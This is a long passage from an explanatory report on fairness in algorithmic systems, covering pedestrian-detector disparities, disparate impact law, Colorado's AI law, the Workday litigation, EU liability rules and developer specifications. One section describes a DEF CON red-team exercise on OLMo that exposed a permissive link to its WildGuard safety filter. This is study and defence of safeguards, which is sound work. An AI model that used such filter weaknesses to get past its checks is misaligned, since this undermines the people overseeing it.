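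Researchers can test whether a lack of examples matters by removing a group from the training data. *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) did this for face detection, using 16,256 images labelled by perceived ethnicity and sex. Detectors found Black people's faces less reliably, and leaving Black people out of the training data widened the disparity more than leaving out any other ethnic group. This shows that the examples matter, but not that a shortage of them caused the disparity that remained when the group was included. To show that, researchers would have to add examples and find that the disparity closes.

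Detectors can miss a group often even when the data contain many examples of it. About three quarters of the people in Khoshkdahan and colleagues' data had straight elbows, yet the detectors missed them more often than people with bent elbows. Extra training can also help one group and hurt another. When the researchers trained the general-purpose detector YOLOv12-S further on pedestrian pictures, the gap by leg position at a threshold of 0.75 fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points, but the gap between people seen from the side and people seen from behind rose from 7.7 to 11.5. This is a bad trade-off because people seen from the side are often crossing the road.

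### Why base rates don't excuse a missed pedestrian

The lender can answer a complaint about approvals by pointing out that fewer people in group B would repay. A carmaker can't defend a gap in miss rates this way, because a miss rate is calculated only from people who were actually there. Children made up about 3% of the people whom Li and colleagues' annotators labelled by age. If children are equally rare in training data, that may explain why a detector built to minimise its total errors does badly on them, but it is no reason to think that a child in front of the car is less likely to be a pedestrian.

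Groups can still differ in their circumstances. If members of one group more often walk after dark, the group's overall miss rate will be higher even when the detector has the same miss rate for every group under the same light. Comparing the groups within each condition avoids this confusion. In the earlier version of Li and colleagues' study, the skin-tone gap appeared both by day and by night, so the time of day could not have produced it.

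### Research models and cars on the road

All of these detection tests used research models on single photographs. A car takes many pictures of a person as it approaches them, often has sensors besides cameras, and may slow down for an object it cannot identify. A 47% miss rate for children in photographs therefore does not mean that a car would miss nearly half the children it encounters. The gap between groups could be smaller in a complete car, or just as large in relative terms if the car's sensors share the same weakness.

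Incidents involving deployed vehicles give a different kind of evidence. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reviews several, including one in which an autonomous vehicle dragged a pedestrian after a human driver had hit them, and others in which vehicles blocked the emergency services. Such incidents reveal dangerous behaviour that no photograph test would find, but nobody can calculate a miss rate by age or skin tone from them because the people the vehicles passed safely aren't counted. To find out whether a particular car has the disparity, a regulator would need results for the whole vehicle, separated by group, distance and lighting.

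### Hazards without a malfunction

Road-vehicle engineers distinguish a system that breaks from one that works as built and is still dangerous. The standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed sensor. Another standard, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Under this standard, ISO 21448, these hazards come from a functional insufficiency, either a gap in the specification or a limit on what the technology can do. The insufficiency leads to dangerous behaviour when some condition triggers it, such as low sun shining into a camera.

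A higher miss rate for children can come from an insufficient specification or from a limit of the technology. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) sketches a specification that sets a separate target for each combination of light and weather. In its example, a detector must recognise 90% of pedestrians by day and 85% at night. Suppose that children make up 3% of pedestrians and that a detector finds 92% of adults but only 50% of children by day. It meets the daytime target because it finds about 91% of pedestrians overall. The insufficiency is then in the specification, which sets no target for children. If the specification did set one and no available detector could reach it, the insufficiency would be a limit of the technology.

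The standard fits only partly, because it is about unreasonable risk, not equality. A detector that missed 40% of adults and 40% of children would be a serious hazard without any disparity. Another might miss so few people in either group that the remaining risk was acceptable, even if it missed children twice as often. An engineer who used the standard alone could accept the second detector. Someone who thinks children should be at least as safe as adults would need a separate requirement for that.

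Whether a detector's misses endanger people depends on what the car does next. Bennaceur and colleagues' braking rule protected children without improving the detector. A safety engineer could reasonably consider the hazard fixed, even though tests of detection alone would show no change.

### Safety failure or ethical failure

Sifakis (2026) argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that writers who call these disparities ethical failures of AI often misidentify the kind of failure. The article's example is a Tesla driver who died after the car's Autopilot software failed to recognise an oncoming truck. For Sifakis, an ethical violation is a decision that knowingly breaks a moral norm, so establishing one requires evidence about what the system knew and how it reasoned. Autopilot never recognised the truck, so it did not decide to hit it. The software breached a safety requirement, and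 responsibility lies with the people and organisations that designed, deployed and operated it.

A detector that misses children has not chosen adults over children. It is more useful to treat the failure as a breach of a safety requirement, because blaming the machine can distract attention from its makers, and an engineer can test a safety requirement much more easily than a machine's morals. But this works only if there is a requirement that the failure breaches. If the manufacturer and the regulator have agreed only on an average level of safety, a car can meet it while putting children at much greater risk than adults.

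An average changes very little when results change for only a small group. The earlier figures from Li and colleagues imply that the detectors missed about 27.5% of adults and children combined. If the detectors had missed every child, that rate would have risen only to about 29.1%.

A system can improve average safety while making one group less safe. Suppose that over some distance, human drivers kill 90 adults and 10 children. Over the same distance, one self-driving car would kill 42 adults and 8 children, and another would kill 35 adults and 15 children. Both halve the number of deaths, so their average safety is the same. The first makes both groups safer, and delaying it until the risks were equal would lead to more deaths. The second saves more adults than the first but kills five more children than human drivers do. A regulator that approves both because they meet the same average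 has accepted this transfer of risk from adults to children, perhaps without noticing.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that everyday design decisions raise more serious ethical issues than rare dilemmas do, because design decisions distribute risk among everyone on the road. Examples include the choice of a threshold, a sensor or an average safety target. Public discussion has concentrated on the dilemmas, such as whether a car should sacrifice its passenger to save several pedestrians.

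Sifakis could accept much of this reply, since the article allows that an accident may raise ethical questions about design, deployment and supervision. The two sides differ more over fairness itself. Sifakis compares an unfair AI system to an unfair process scheduler, which shares a computer's processing time among programs, and thinks it absurd to call the scheduler unethical. Sifakis is right about the scheduler, but a delayed program does not suffer as a child hit by a car does. The size of the gap in a detector's miss rates is a technical fact, but people make an ethical decision about how large a gap to allow, even if they never write it down.

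A team that releases a car without checking how often its pedestrian detector misses children has a fault in its specification. If the team checked, found a large gap between children and adults, and released the car anyway, it made a choice and should be able to explain what it gained in exchange, such as fewer false alarms. Ignorance is also becoming a weaker excuse because, as Khoshkdahan and colleagues note, Brandao had already reported in 2019 that detectors overlooked children more often than adults.

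## Judging the disparity under the law

A court hearing a complaint about the lender's model may have to decide whether the lender discriminated unlawfully, or whether the company that built the model sold a defective product. These questions belong to different branches of law. A refused applicant from group B would normally raise the first, and the parents of a child hit by a self-driving car would raise the second about the car. An engineer's finding that the software has a fault can be evidence in either case, but it does not decide the case.

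### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disproportionately burdens a protected group. Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* explains that an employer can be liable for disparate impact without consciously intending to discriminate, unless business necessity justifies the policy.

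The Supreme Court first accepted this theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black candidates than white ones, and the company could not show that they had much to do with the work. Employees who had never met the requirements were doing the same jobs satisfactorily. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* recounts that Congress amended Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination, in 1991, and that the theory has also been recognized under fair housing and equal credit laws.

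A claim under Title VII has three steps:

1. The claimant identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a disparity.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's needs with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

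The party with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is missing. Age claims fall under a separate statute that gives employers an easier defence. The employer has to show only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

### The four-fifths rule and the loan figures

Many American employers use the four-fifths rule to check for a disparity at the first step. It comes from guidelines on employee selection that federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. For the lender's model, the ratio is

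30% / 60% = 0.5

If approvals in group A stayed the same, the lender would have to approve 480 people in group B instead of 300 to reach 0.8. This is only an illustration, because the rule was written for employment, not lending.

Even in employment, the four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. If an employer hires six of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from another, the ratio of the hiring rates is 0.5, below the 0.8 threshold, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. If it hires 600 of 1,000 and 500 of 1,000, the ratio is 0.83, which passes, although chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The guidelines allow exceptions in both situations. The ratio also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. If an employer hires 2% of one group and 1% of another, the ratio of the hiring rates is 0.5. The rejection rates are 98% and 99%, and their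 ratio is about 0.99.

Even a lender that predicted repayment perfectly would have a ratio of 0.5, because the base rates differ. Failing the four-fifths rule therefore gives a claimant a starting point but can't settle whether a practice is unlawful.

### Necessity and alternatives

If a court applied all three steps to the lender, the lender would defend its model by showing that it separates good borrowers from bad ones. In both groups, approved applicants repay far more often than refused applicants would have, though a real lender could only estimate the rate for refused applicants. This is good evidence that the score measures something relevant.

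The claimant may still be able to challenge a narrower practice. If the lender instructs its staff to class seasonal work as unstable income, it might have to justify that instruction, and the accuracy of the whole model would be a poor defence. The same applies to a label that counts anyone who once fell 90 days behind as a bad risk. The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which predicted cost instead of need, would have been open to the same challenge.

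At the third step, the claimant needs a workable alternative. For example, the lender might add records of rent payments to its model and so approve another 50 applicants in group B, of whom 40 would repay. It would then approve 350 people in that group, and 280 of them, still 80%, would repay. The ratio of approval rates would rise from 0.5 to 0.58, which still fails the four-fifths rule, but the claimant has to show only that the alternative reduces the disparity and serves the lender's needs. The lender could reply that the records cost too much, or that the improvement would disappear with next year's applicants.

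If the groups were races, the lender could not just set a lower threshold for group B. That would be disparate treatment, because two applicants with the same score would get different decisions based on their race. For employment tests, the 1991 amendments expressly forbid different cut-off scores by race or sex. Hardt and colleagues' method for equalising error rates sets a separate threshold for each group, so it is legally risky in the United States. Using a better label or additional information for everyone in the same way is much safer.

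### What the April 2025 order could change

On 23 April 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) argues that such liability violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment because it requires "race-oriented policies and practices to rebalance outcomes along racial lines". Civil rights groups reject this reading of the law. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order*, the order pushed agencies to drop pending disparate-impact cases and to ask courts to lift settlements and injunctions already won in earlier ones.

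An executive order directs federal agencies. It can't amend a statute or stop a private person from suing under one, so its effect depends on where each rule against disparate impact comes from.

| Area | Source of the rule | What federal agencies did | What they could not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII, as Congress amended it in 1991 | Gave enforcement a low priority | Workers' right to sue |
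| Programmes with federal funding | Agencies' regulations under Title VI | The Justice Department repealed its own impact rules in December 2025 | The statute's ban on intentional discrimination |
| Consumer credit | Regulators' and courts' reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The consumer finance regulator proposed in November 2025 to reject that reading | The courts' power to interpret the Act |
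| State law | State statutes | The Justice Department backed a challenge in court | The statutes themselves, unless a court or Congress overrides them |

The order had its most direct effect on Title VI, which bars racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. According to Holland & Knight's *Executive Order* (2025), the order withdrew earlier presidents' approval of the Justice Department's impact regulations and told the attorney general to begin repealing or amending them. Private people had been unable to sue under those regulations since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, so nobody else could take over enforcement when the department gave them up.

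The law is least certain on credit, which is also the area that matters most to the lender. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination against applicants, but unlike Title VII it doesn't explicitly mention disparate impact. Regulators had accepted disparate-impact claims for decades under Regulation B, the rules that implement the Act. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes those rules, proposed to state that the Act does not authorise such claims. That change would affect what the bureau enforces, but judges could still read the Act differently, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. A lender that relied on the bureau alone would also overlook state law.

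In employment, the order mainly took away federal support for private claimants. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that before the order, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI. But it had filed a brief supporting the applicant who sued the software company Workday. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the guidance cited in that brief, on assessing the adverse impact of algorithms, was later deleted.

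Private claimants have trouble filling the gap. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta employees' lawsuit* (2026) describes a suit by 26 people who allege that Meta used discriminatory AI tools to choose whom to lay off. The judge declined to block the dismissals and said the workers "were not in the rooms where it happened". Like most American workers, they had also agreed to settle disputes in private arbitration, which prevents them from suing as a group and keeps the evidence confidential. So a lack of judgments against such tools is weak evidence that they are lawful.

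### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado tried to make companies look for disparities before anyone sued. Its Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, would have required developers of AI systems, and businesses that deploy them, to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as those about loans, jobs and housing. These companies would also have had to assess their systems' impact and make disclosures to the attorney general.

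The law never took effect. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) gives the sequence of events. Legislators had already postponed its start from February to June 2026 when Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. Three days later, a magistrate judge approved an order in which the attorney general promised not to enforce the law until the court had ruled on a request for an injunction. xAI and the attorney general had agreed on the order's terms, and the judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional, although news reports often described the order as the court blocking the law.

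The department became involved after a second executive order, issued in December 2025, directed the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome. According to LexBlog, the department acted through a task force that the order required it to create. Like the first order, this one can send government lawyers to court but cannot override a state's statute, which only a court or Congress can do.

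Colorado replaced the law on 14 May 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and contains no general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A lender that uses a covered system will have to:

- tell applicants beforehand that it uses one,
- explain the system's role within 30 days of a refusal,
- tell applicants how to correct wrong personal data, though not the score itself, and
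- offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. The police inspectors' findings about face searches suggest that many reviews do not meet this standard.

EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that many industries are exempt and that individuals cannot enforce their rights in court. The second objection is true of the new rights to notice and review, which only the attorney general can enforce. But the replacement law leaves existing discrimination law in place, so a refused applicant can still sue for discrimination. Neither using an automated system nor complying with the new rules is a defence.

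The replacement also divides responsibility between a developer and its customers according to their relative fault. A developer is liable only if the customer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, advertised or otherwise provided for. If a company sells a model for credit cards and a lender uses it for mortgages, the lender alone will probably be liable for the results. The developer must also give customers a description of the system's intended uses, training data and known limitations, so a reviewer in Colorado should have at least part of a written specification.

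The legal challenge may continue, because the agreed order allows xAI to seek an injunction after the attorney general adopts rules for the replacement law. The legislature wants those rules by 1 January 2027, and Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that a hearing on them was due on 26 October. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, described a federal proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination for criticism two months after the state had repealed it.

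### Whether correcting a disparity distorts the output

The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's first law required unequal treatment that the Constitution forbids, because a company that must prevent unintended differences between races has to monitor results by race and adjust its system accordingly. The law also exempted systems designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, so in the department's view it prohibited some racial discrimination and permitted the rest. An official also said that such laws "force AI models to produce false results". xAI argued that the law made developers build the state's preferred viewpoints into their products.

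The accuracy argument has some force against requiring equal results. When groups repay at different rates, a score altered to equalise approvals would no longer estimate repayment accurately.

But disparate impact law does not require equal results. An employer with an accurate and relevant test can defend it at the second step, and the claimant then has to find an alternative that works as well. Colorado's first law defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, so a disparity alone would not have breached it. The argument also assumes that the system already predicts the right thing accurately. The hospital algorithm did not, and Obermeyer and colleagues reduced the disparity by changing what it was trained to predict, without falsifying any prediction.

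Defenders of disparate impact law also point out that intent is hard to prove, and that a harmful rule does the same damage whether or not anyone intended it. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that scores everyone by postcode alone. Without a claim based on effects, an applicant refused by that bank would have to find evidence that its managers intended to discriminate.

The constitutional argument is harder to dismiss, because an employer that fears a lawsuit may adjust its numbers until they pass the four-fifths rule, which is cheaper than proving at trial that a test is necessary. The parties in Colorado never got far enough to present evidence on how often this happens. The risk is a good reason to prefer remedies that improve the label or the data over those that change scores by group. It is a weaker reason to stop examining results by group, since a company that never does so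 will not discover a mistake like the hospital algorithm's.

### What the Workday rulings decided

The most closely watched American case is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley brought in 2023 against a company that sells software employers use to handle job applications. An early order, *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), lists claims of disparate impact by race, age and disability. The first obstacle was that Workday was not the employer. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue because employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, which would make the company their agent.

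In March 2026, Lin ruled that the federal age discrimination statute protects job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling before the case ended, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

Her ruling of 22 June 2026 dealt with later changes to the complaint. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, go through it claim by claim:

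- The claims under California's employment law can proceed even for applicants elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state. Workday can be directly liable for its own part in the screening.
- One applicant can argue that the tools screen out people with disabilities by using proxies, such as patterns that suggest medical leave.
- A claim of discrimination against Asian Americans failed because the applicant had not asked permission to add it.
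- A theory that Workday was liable as an employer, because it used the same procedures for its own staff, failed for a similar reason.

At this stage, a judge assumes the factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim, so none of this establishes that the software discriminated. Lin rejected the claim about Asian Americans on procedural grounds alone, so she did not find that they had received equal treatment.

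Workday denies the allegations. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), it said that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". That would be a reasonable answer to a claim of disparate treatment, but not to one of disparate impact, because a model that does not use protected traits can still produce unequal outcomes. The lender's model, for example, passes every flip test and still approves half as large a share of group B. Workday also said that it tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. The results of those tests would be more relevant evidence if the company produced them in court.

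The next dispute is whether applicants can sue together. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the proposed classes for the other claims could include millions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues in its filings of 10 November that two different companies built the three features at issue, that each employer decides whether to switch them on, and that for most of those who joined there is no evidence that the features ever scored them. These points matter for the first step of a disparate impact claim, where the applicants must identify a particular practice and connect it to the disparity.

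The measurements in the filings are limited so far. The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data from Workday and its customers contain no ages. Workday says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or no reply, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison proves little, because most job applications end that way with or without AI. A useful comparison would measure the gap between groups for similar jobs, with a feature on and with it off. The judge will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

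### A defective product in European law

In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability rules and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date. Older products remain under the old rules.

A product is defective under the directive if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is objective, so a court considers what the public at large may expect, not what the injured person believed or the manufacturer specified. A car can therefore be legally defective even if it does everything its designers specified. The court also takes into account the product's foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning after release, the safety rules that apply to it, and the particular needs of the people it is intended for.

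The directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes inside a device or over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. After the sale, a manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by its own updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. These provisions would help with the difficulty the judge described in the Meta case.

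However, the directive provides compensation only for death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, state that discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely economic loss should not trigger liability on their own, but they leave other routes to compensation open.

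A refused loan applicant in Europe therefore cannot bring a claim under this directive on the basis of the model's discrimination alone, and would have to use equality law instead. EU law has its own version of disparate impact, called indirect discrimination. Under this rule, a neutral practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

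If a self-driving car hits and injures a child, the directive covers that kind of damage. The parents could use evidence that the car's detector misses children far more often than adults. If the public is entitled to expect a car to brake for children, the manufacturer could not defend itself by showing that the car met its average target for pedestrians. But the difference in detection rates would not itself be the defect, because the directive, like the engineering standard ISO 21448, is about safety rather than equality.

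The health algorithm falls between these cases. A patient who missed out on extra care and became seriously ill would have suffered a personal injury, but would have to show that the score, rather than a doctor or the illness itself, caused it. The directive's presumptions might help, though the patient could find it hard to show even that a higher score would probably have led to better health.

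### Design defects in American law

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts use two main tests for defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, which resembles the European one, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test works well for a chair that collapses, but few consumers have definite expectations about how a pedestrian detector should perform at night.

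Many courts therefore use a risk-utility test. Under the version in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential 1998 summary of American law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Suppose adding thermal cameras to 100,000 self-driving cars would raise the price of each car by $200 and prevent ten deaths in total over the cars' lifetime. The cameras would cost $20 million, or $2 million for each life saved, and a jury could well find that the manufacturer should have included them.

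The alternative design resembles the less discriminatory alternative in a disparate impact case. In both, the claimant has to propose something the defendant could have done, and evidence that a team tested and rejected such an option would be valuable. But a product liability court compares injuries with costs, and has no separate reason to consider whether the injuries fall equally on different groups. The European directive gives alternatives less weight, since it does not treat a product as defective merely because a better one exists.

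American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, and they generally do not allow product liability claims for purely financial losses. The applicants the lender refused would do no better under these rules than under the European ones.

### The EU AI Act's duties on bias

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) regulates systems before they harm anyone. Its high-risk category includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants, many systems used in policing, and many safety components of regulated products. Most duties concerning bias fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name.

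Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people on whom customers will use the system. The provider has to examine the data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. If it cannot do this effectively with other data, it may use sensitive information, such as people's ethnic origin, under strict safeguards, which removes a common excuse for not measuring disparities.

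Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. For systems that keep learning, the provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs become training data. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe, where appropriate, how the system performs for the specific groups it is meant to be used on.

These articles would require a provider to examine whether the lender's records represent group B properly. They do not specify whether to equalise approval rates, true positive rates or anything else, and they set no maximum gap, whereas some regulators set numeric limits on performance. A model with a gap of 30 percentage points could comply if its data were sound and the gap did not amount to unlawful discrimination. Breaching the duties can still matter in a product liability case, because a court may presume a product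 defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred.

The start date depends on a later amendment. The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as lending and hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as machinery. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, respectively. The amendment's dates replace the original ones wherever it applies, and providers can find the current dates in the latest consolidated text.

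## Deciding who sets the requirement

Discrimination law would rule out some models for the lender, and the EU AI Act would make the model's provider look for bias. Neither settles which rate the lender should equalise or how large a gap it may leave, so somebody has to choose. The company that built the model, the lender, public authorities and loan applicants all have a claim to make that choice. Their authority comes from different sources, and the requirements they write can easily conflict.

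### The developer

A developer controls how its model is trained and offers the product under a description, which customers have to rely on because they can't inspect what the model learned. The best-known public example is the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), one reason for publishing it is that a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature".

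Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from many departments approve the final text. The document ranks instructions in what OpenAI calls a chain of command. Hard rules, such as the one against helping someone make a bomb, apply to everyone. Below them are defaults, which apply when neither the business using the model nor the person talking to it has expressed a preference. An explicit instruction can override any default, and hints from the context can also override some, such as those on tone.

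OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganising it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

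Equality between groups is not one of the five values. In the version from a year earlier, OpenAI (2025) wrote in the chapter on style, under the heading "Love humanity", that the assistant "should treat all demographics equally". The revision removed most of the detailed style guidance, so anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to that sentence needs to check which version was in force at the time.

The sentence would settle only simple cases. A model that estimates a lower salary for the same résumé when the name and pronoun are female, as Keita and colleagues found some older models did, is plainly not treating demographics equally. But the sentence would not help a lender choose between equal opportunity and demographic parity, since supporters of both think they are asking for equal treatment. The sentence was also a default that an explicit instruction could override.

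When no instruction covers a situation, OpenAI relies on the model's judgement. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the aim as good judgement that stays faithful to human intent and oversight. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the company limits that judgement by warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should instead point out consequences the user may have overlooked and let them decide.

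This works for an angry email, OpenAI's example, because the user can reread it and reconsider. But a recruiter who asks for one salary estimate cannot know that the estimates for women are lower on average, so the approach works badly for disparities.

Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so a reader or a model can't learn from them what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The five values often conflict, and a reader needs examples most in those cases.

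A developer that writes the standard can also rewrite it. OpenAI treats it as a serious bug when training produces behaviour that departs from the Spec, but it may fix the mismatch by changing either the behaviour or the Spec. In its defence, OpenAI argues that publishing the rules makes any change public. This is reasonable, because critics can use dated versions to show that the company changed the standard after failing to meet it.

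Outsiders can also test models against a developer's published specification. *SpecEval* (2025) presents an automated audit that extracts statements from the specification, generates prompts to test them, and uses models, including the developer's own, to judge the answers. The audit verifies only whether a model follows its specification, so a model could pass while treating groups unequally in a way the specification doesn't mention.

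### Flaws judged against the documentation

In August 2024, hackers at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas tested a way for outsiders to hold a developer to its documentation. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Behaviour counted as a flaw if it was unexpected and outside the "defined intent and scope" of the design. Participants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

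A panel from the institute and its partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged whether the problem in each report was important, supported by the evidence, and a violation of the documentation. The main document was the model card, which combined test results with a statement of what OLMo was for. The organisers had made lofty claims so that participants would have something to refute. McGregor and colleagues point out that without a stated intent, "there is no way to show violation of that intent".

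The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, most commonly because the participant had found only one prompt that produced a harmful answer. One bad answer from a probabilistic system does not show a systematic flaw. The panel then began paying $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for evidence of a more general failure. A security engineer frustrated by the rejections learned to produce that evidence and left with $2,350. Anyone who reports a disparity has to provide evidence of a general failure from the start.

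Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. According to the model card, OLMo supported all common uses of language models, which a reader could take to include legal advice. Another document excluded this use, but participants had not received it. In response, the panel amended the card to exclude legal advice.

The amendment did not change OLMo, but an answer that departed from the card before the amendment was outside the card's scope afterwards. The warning may well protect careful users, but a developer could also respond to a disparity by amending the card and leaving the model unchanged. If somebody shows that a credit model is less accurate for group B, the developer can exclude those applicants from the card's scope, and lenders that already use the model may carry on as before.

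McGregor and colleagues call this approach denylisting, in which the vendor forbids uses that turn out to be unsafe and leaves the rest open. Under the alternative, allowlisting, the vendor lists the uses it supports, and users should assume that others are unsupported. The choice determines how users should treat missing information. If the card for a credit model gives no results for group B, denylisting lets a lender use the model on that group until somebody demonstrates a problem, while allowlisting requires the lender to have evidence first.

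McGregor and colleagues think a combination is probably ideal. For disparities, there is a good case for leaning towards allowlisting, because a model may serve only a small group badly, and it can take thousands of decisions to prove that they are losing out.

Documentation can also describe the wrong thing. OLMo ran alongside a safety filter called WildGuard, and the panel discovered during the event that the two were connected more permissively than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it triggered a new prompt asking OLMo to refuse, instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal. McGregor and colleagues therefore want documentation to cover the whole system. The panel also had to decide what counted as harmful when laws and taboos differ between cultures. At DEF CON, the developer and its partner still decided what the evidence supplied by outsiders meant.

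### The organisation that uses the system

The lender can reply that it knows better than any developer what its loans are for. It is responsible for the lending decisions and usually sets the threshold. It can write its requirement into a purchase contract, an acceptance test or an internal policy.

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) argues that no automatic check can take over this role. The article is about software security, where AI models increasingly write programs, defend them and search them for weaknesses. An automatic check compares a program with a stated property. If the property permits a harm or omits a case, the program passes, and "only the owner of the requirement is positioned to adjudicate it".

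More checks do not solve this, as Ghanem's model of shared failures helps to show. Let b(x) be the probability that the builder makes some kind of mistake in situation x, and t(x) the probability that the checker misses it. Averaged over all situations, the chance that a mistake is made and gets through is

E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The covariance is positive when the builder and the checker tend to fail in the same situations. If each fails 10% of the time, a mistake gets through in 1% of cases when their failures are unrelated and in 10% when they always fail together.

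Using different models reduces the problem. Ghanem cites an experiment in which five coding agents produced 48 versions of a program from one specification. Taking a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Many of the remaining shared failures occurred where the specification was hard or ambiguous. If the lender's requirement omits group B altogether, every checker that relies on it will miss the omission, so t in the formula is 1 for that mistake however many checkers there are.

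Ghanem claims that the owner is entitled to decide, not that the owner is infallible. But Ghanem assigns the requirement to "whoever the system is for", and that is harder to identify in lending or policing than in security. A face search is for the police, and police chiefs reversed an increase in the threshold when forces complained of losing leads. The search also affects the people whom the software wrongly matches, who didn't ask for it. Ghanem explains why a program can't overrule the lender, but not why the applicants can't.

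The lender's best argument for setting the requirement is that somebody has to be accountable, and applicants would not bear the losses if they set a requirement that led to many unpaid loans. This is a good reason to let the lender choose between acceptable requirements, but it does not show that whatever the lender chooses is acceptable.

### Limits on who sees housing ads

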